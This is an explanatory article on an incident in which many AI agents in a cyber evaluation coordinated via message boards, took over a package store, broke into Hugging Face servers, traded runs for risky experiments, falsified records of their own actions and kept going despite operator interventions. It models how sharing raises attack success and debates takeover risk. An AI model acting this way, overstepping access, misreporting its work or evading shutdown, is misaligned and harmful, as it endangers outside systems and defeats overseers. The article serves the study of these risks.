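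The agents developed rules for shared work, such as naming an owner for a file or calling a hold before a risky change. In one team, only the owner was supposed to replace a certain file in the store. The file disappeared and the owner stopped responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. The owner later came back and thanked it. The agents had improvised a form of failover, which engineers often design into systems so that a backup takes over when a component fails.

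A simple calculation shows why sharing discoveries can matter more than the number of agents. Suppose that an attack has n steps, and that each agent gets one try at every step and finds a way through it with probability q. An agent working alone succeeds with probability qⁿ. If N agents share everything, each step needs only one of them to find a way, so the group succeeds with probability

(1 − (1 − q)^N)ⁿ

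For an attack with four steps and q = 10%, this gives:

| Number of agents | At least one succeeds working alone | The group succeeds by sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 7 | 0.07% | 7% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 700 | 7% | practically 100% |

Sharing works like a verified checkpoint after every step, since no agent has to repeat a step that another has completed. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that agents fail independently, that they can recognise a real discovery and that failed attempts alert nobody. Recognising a discovery was fairly easy in this attack, because a stolen credential either works or doesn't. Independence is more doubtful, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model and could have got stuck at the same step.

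### Runs given up for information

Agents could answer some questions only with an experiment that might end the run of the agent that tried it. On 9 July, agents wanted to know whether they could trigger a container reset on purpose. One volunteered, announced what it was about to do and sent no further messages. Within ten minutes the others had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test, which kept the rest from losing their runs the same way.

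Later, long-running agents looked for agents that had little budget left, or that expected to fail anyway because they had already seen their flag, and pressed them to run such experiments. An agent with a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues could not determine how that experiment went.

A group of agents can easily gain more from an experiment than it loses by giving up the run. If a run has a 2% chance of passing its task, and using it for an experiment raises the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, the group gives up 0.02 expected passes and gains 3. Even a crash can be useful to a group that shares results, provided the other agents find out what caused it, whereas an operator who depends on one agent simply loses the run.

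These losses did little harm, for reasons that might not hold elsewhere. An agent risked only its score on one task, and a few crashed runs among tens of thousands attracted no attention. An intruder's failed experiment on a well-defended network could expose the whole group. The agents were also unusually willing to help one another. OpenAI thinks this came from training its models to collaborate through an official tool, and the investigators noticed no agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. Agents from rival developers, or with conflicting goals, might not have volunteered.

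### How much the cooperation achieved

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that "even very long-lived agents of a similar capability level likely would not have" reached alone. Some of the experiments needed at least two agents, one to take the risk and another to learn from it. But the investigators did not compare the group with agents working alone, and they say in a footnote that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

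By 13 July, the group had not achieved its main goal of finding a general way past the check on how agents got their flags, and the attack on Hugging Face had turned up nothing useful for this. As far as the investigators could establish, no such check existed. OpenAI graded only the flags, so any agent could have passed by submitting the one it had worked out on the first night.

About 1,200 agents therefore spent much of their effort on an obstacle that did not exist. This looks like a correlated failure, since most of them ran on the same model and relied on the same paper. Sharing, which let the group combine discoveries, spread this mistake just as efficiently. The mistake was also hard to correct, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not report back that it had passed.

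The agents also duplicated much of their work. At least three seem to have solved the same technical problem before the group adopted a later solution, perhaps because none of the three had posted code that others could easily use. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, and nobody wrote to the first mailbox. Several agents announced false patterns in the container resets, and one persuaded others to hurry their experiments by predicting a wave of resets that never came.

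The rules for shared work also failed at times. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite a hold. On 13 July an agent mistakenly posted under another's name, which triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, but at least one of them seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

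### When the coordinators' runs ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but don't know why. An AI analysis had identified 11 agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all 11 were gone by early that morning. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

The drop has at least three possible causes. The group may have depended on a few leaders, but it also lost many ordinary members at the same time, and the attack had already failed to produce what the agents were looking for. The remaining agents also kept some of their ability to organise. On 13 July, an agent that had not been among the 11 coordinated much of the work, and the group regained administrator access to the package store.

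OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, while the board was active, which increased the redundancy. Many of these agents found the board and started work using what was already there. The group did not have to restart failed runs itself, because OpenAI kept launching new ones.

### Alerts that did not end the campaign

OpenAI's account shows why d, the chance that a failed attempt ends an attacker's whole campaign, can be much lower than the chance that someone notices the attempt.

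An internal team saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package store to communicate, and they decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from agents had brought the store down, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access. It took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. Agents then found a different weakness. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs altogether only after another alert on 19 July.

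OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It noticed the agents' activity at least three times before the attack on Hugging Face, but each time new runs could continue the activity. Hugging Face, by contrast, shut the agents out about two days after they first got into its servers. This is only one case, and both companies will presumably react faster next time. The agents also had little need to hide from people, because for most of this time nobody was trying to stop them.

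### The limits of the investigation

The three investigators worked on site for six days over three visits. OpenAI set the scope, gave them about 1,300 transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report, though they write that they disclose any redaction important to their conclusions. They examined very little from before 7 July and nothing from after 13 July. They also could not run the research model, so they could not test how one of its agents would have done alone.

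The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators warn that this may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

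In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could have missed more careful falsifications. The basic numbers are more reliable. The investigators traced all but one of 100 random messages from the board to an agent in their transcripts, though they are less certain about a few of the matches.

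### A major warning or an unlucky combination

Ajeya Cotra, speaking for herself rather than for METR, sees the incident as a major warning, and possibly the last one this clear. Before the investigation, she expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. She now thinks the incident is more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier, which mostly involved single agents tampering with a test, to a full AI takeover. She worries that a future group of agents could try to keep running secretly inside an AI company and recruit each new model the company develops. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up such a hidden operation within about six months. She acknowledges that the July agents made little effort to hide from people.

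OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, describing the incident as an outlier that needed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. The agents also ran without the protections OpenAI uses in its products. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and harness. A Hugging Face employee who worked on that company's own report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

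A hundredfold reduction would matter even more to a group than to separate agents. It would turn 700 participants into 7, and in the four-step example the chance that they succeed by sharing would drop from near certainty to 7%. But OpenAI calls its results preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments.

Its claim that the combination was rare is less convincing. OpenAI deliberately trains for persistence and collaboration, and benchmarks often contain broken tasks. OpenAI's agents had been building message boards since May, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. A break-in at another company may well be a rare result, but agents had cooperated before.

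Neither side disputes that agents pooled their runs; the disagreement is mainly about how often agents will do so against their operator's wishes and what they will aim for. Cotra's prediction depends on agents having a lasting shared goal. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and those that joined the attack often had only vague reasoning about how it would help. The incident is therefore better evidence of what such a group can do than of what future groups will try to do.

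### Who paid for the runs

The attack shows that serious harm doesn't require one agent to work competently without a break. Runs crashed, lost their memory or stopped without warning, yet the intrusion continued for two days. The attack doesn't show that many weak agents are enough, because the persistence of individual agents also contributed. Many of the runs were long, and the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials also discovered how to read the company's files about 19 hours later.

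The group also depended on resources it had not obtained itself. OpenAI paid for all the agents and ran the models on its own computers. The shared store gave the agents a place to meet, and the benchmark gave them a common goal. The agents gained access to some outside machines and storage, which they used to reach the internet, run commands and hold files, but not to run the models.

An escaped agent would have to buy or steal computing power and keep its notes where no one would erase them. If it wanted help, it would also have to find other agents willing to cooperate. The July agents faced none of these problems, so their success is little evidence of whether an agent could solve them. OpenAI could also end the whole effort centrally. In the first hours of 20 July it disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all workloads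 involving the family of research models. One more copy turned up six days later, and OpenAI shut that down too.
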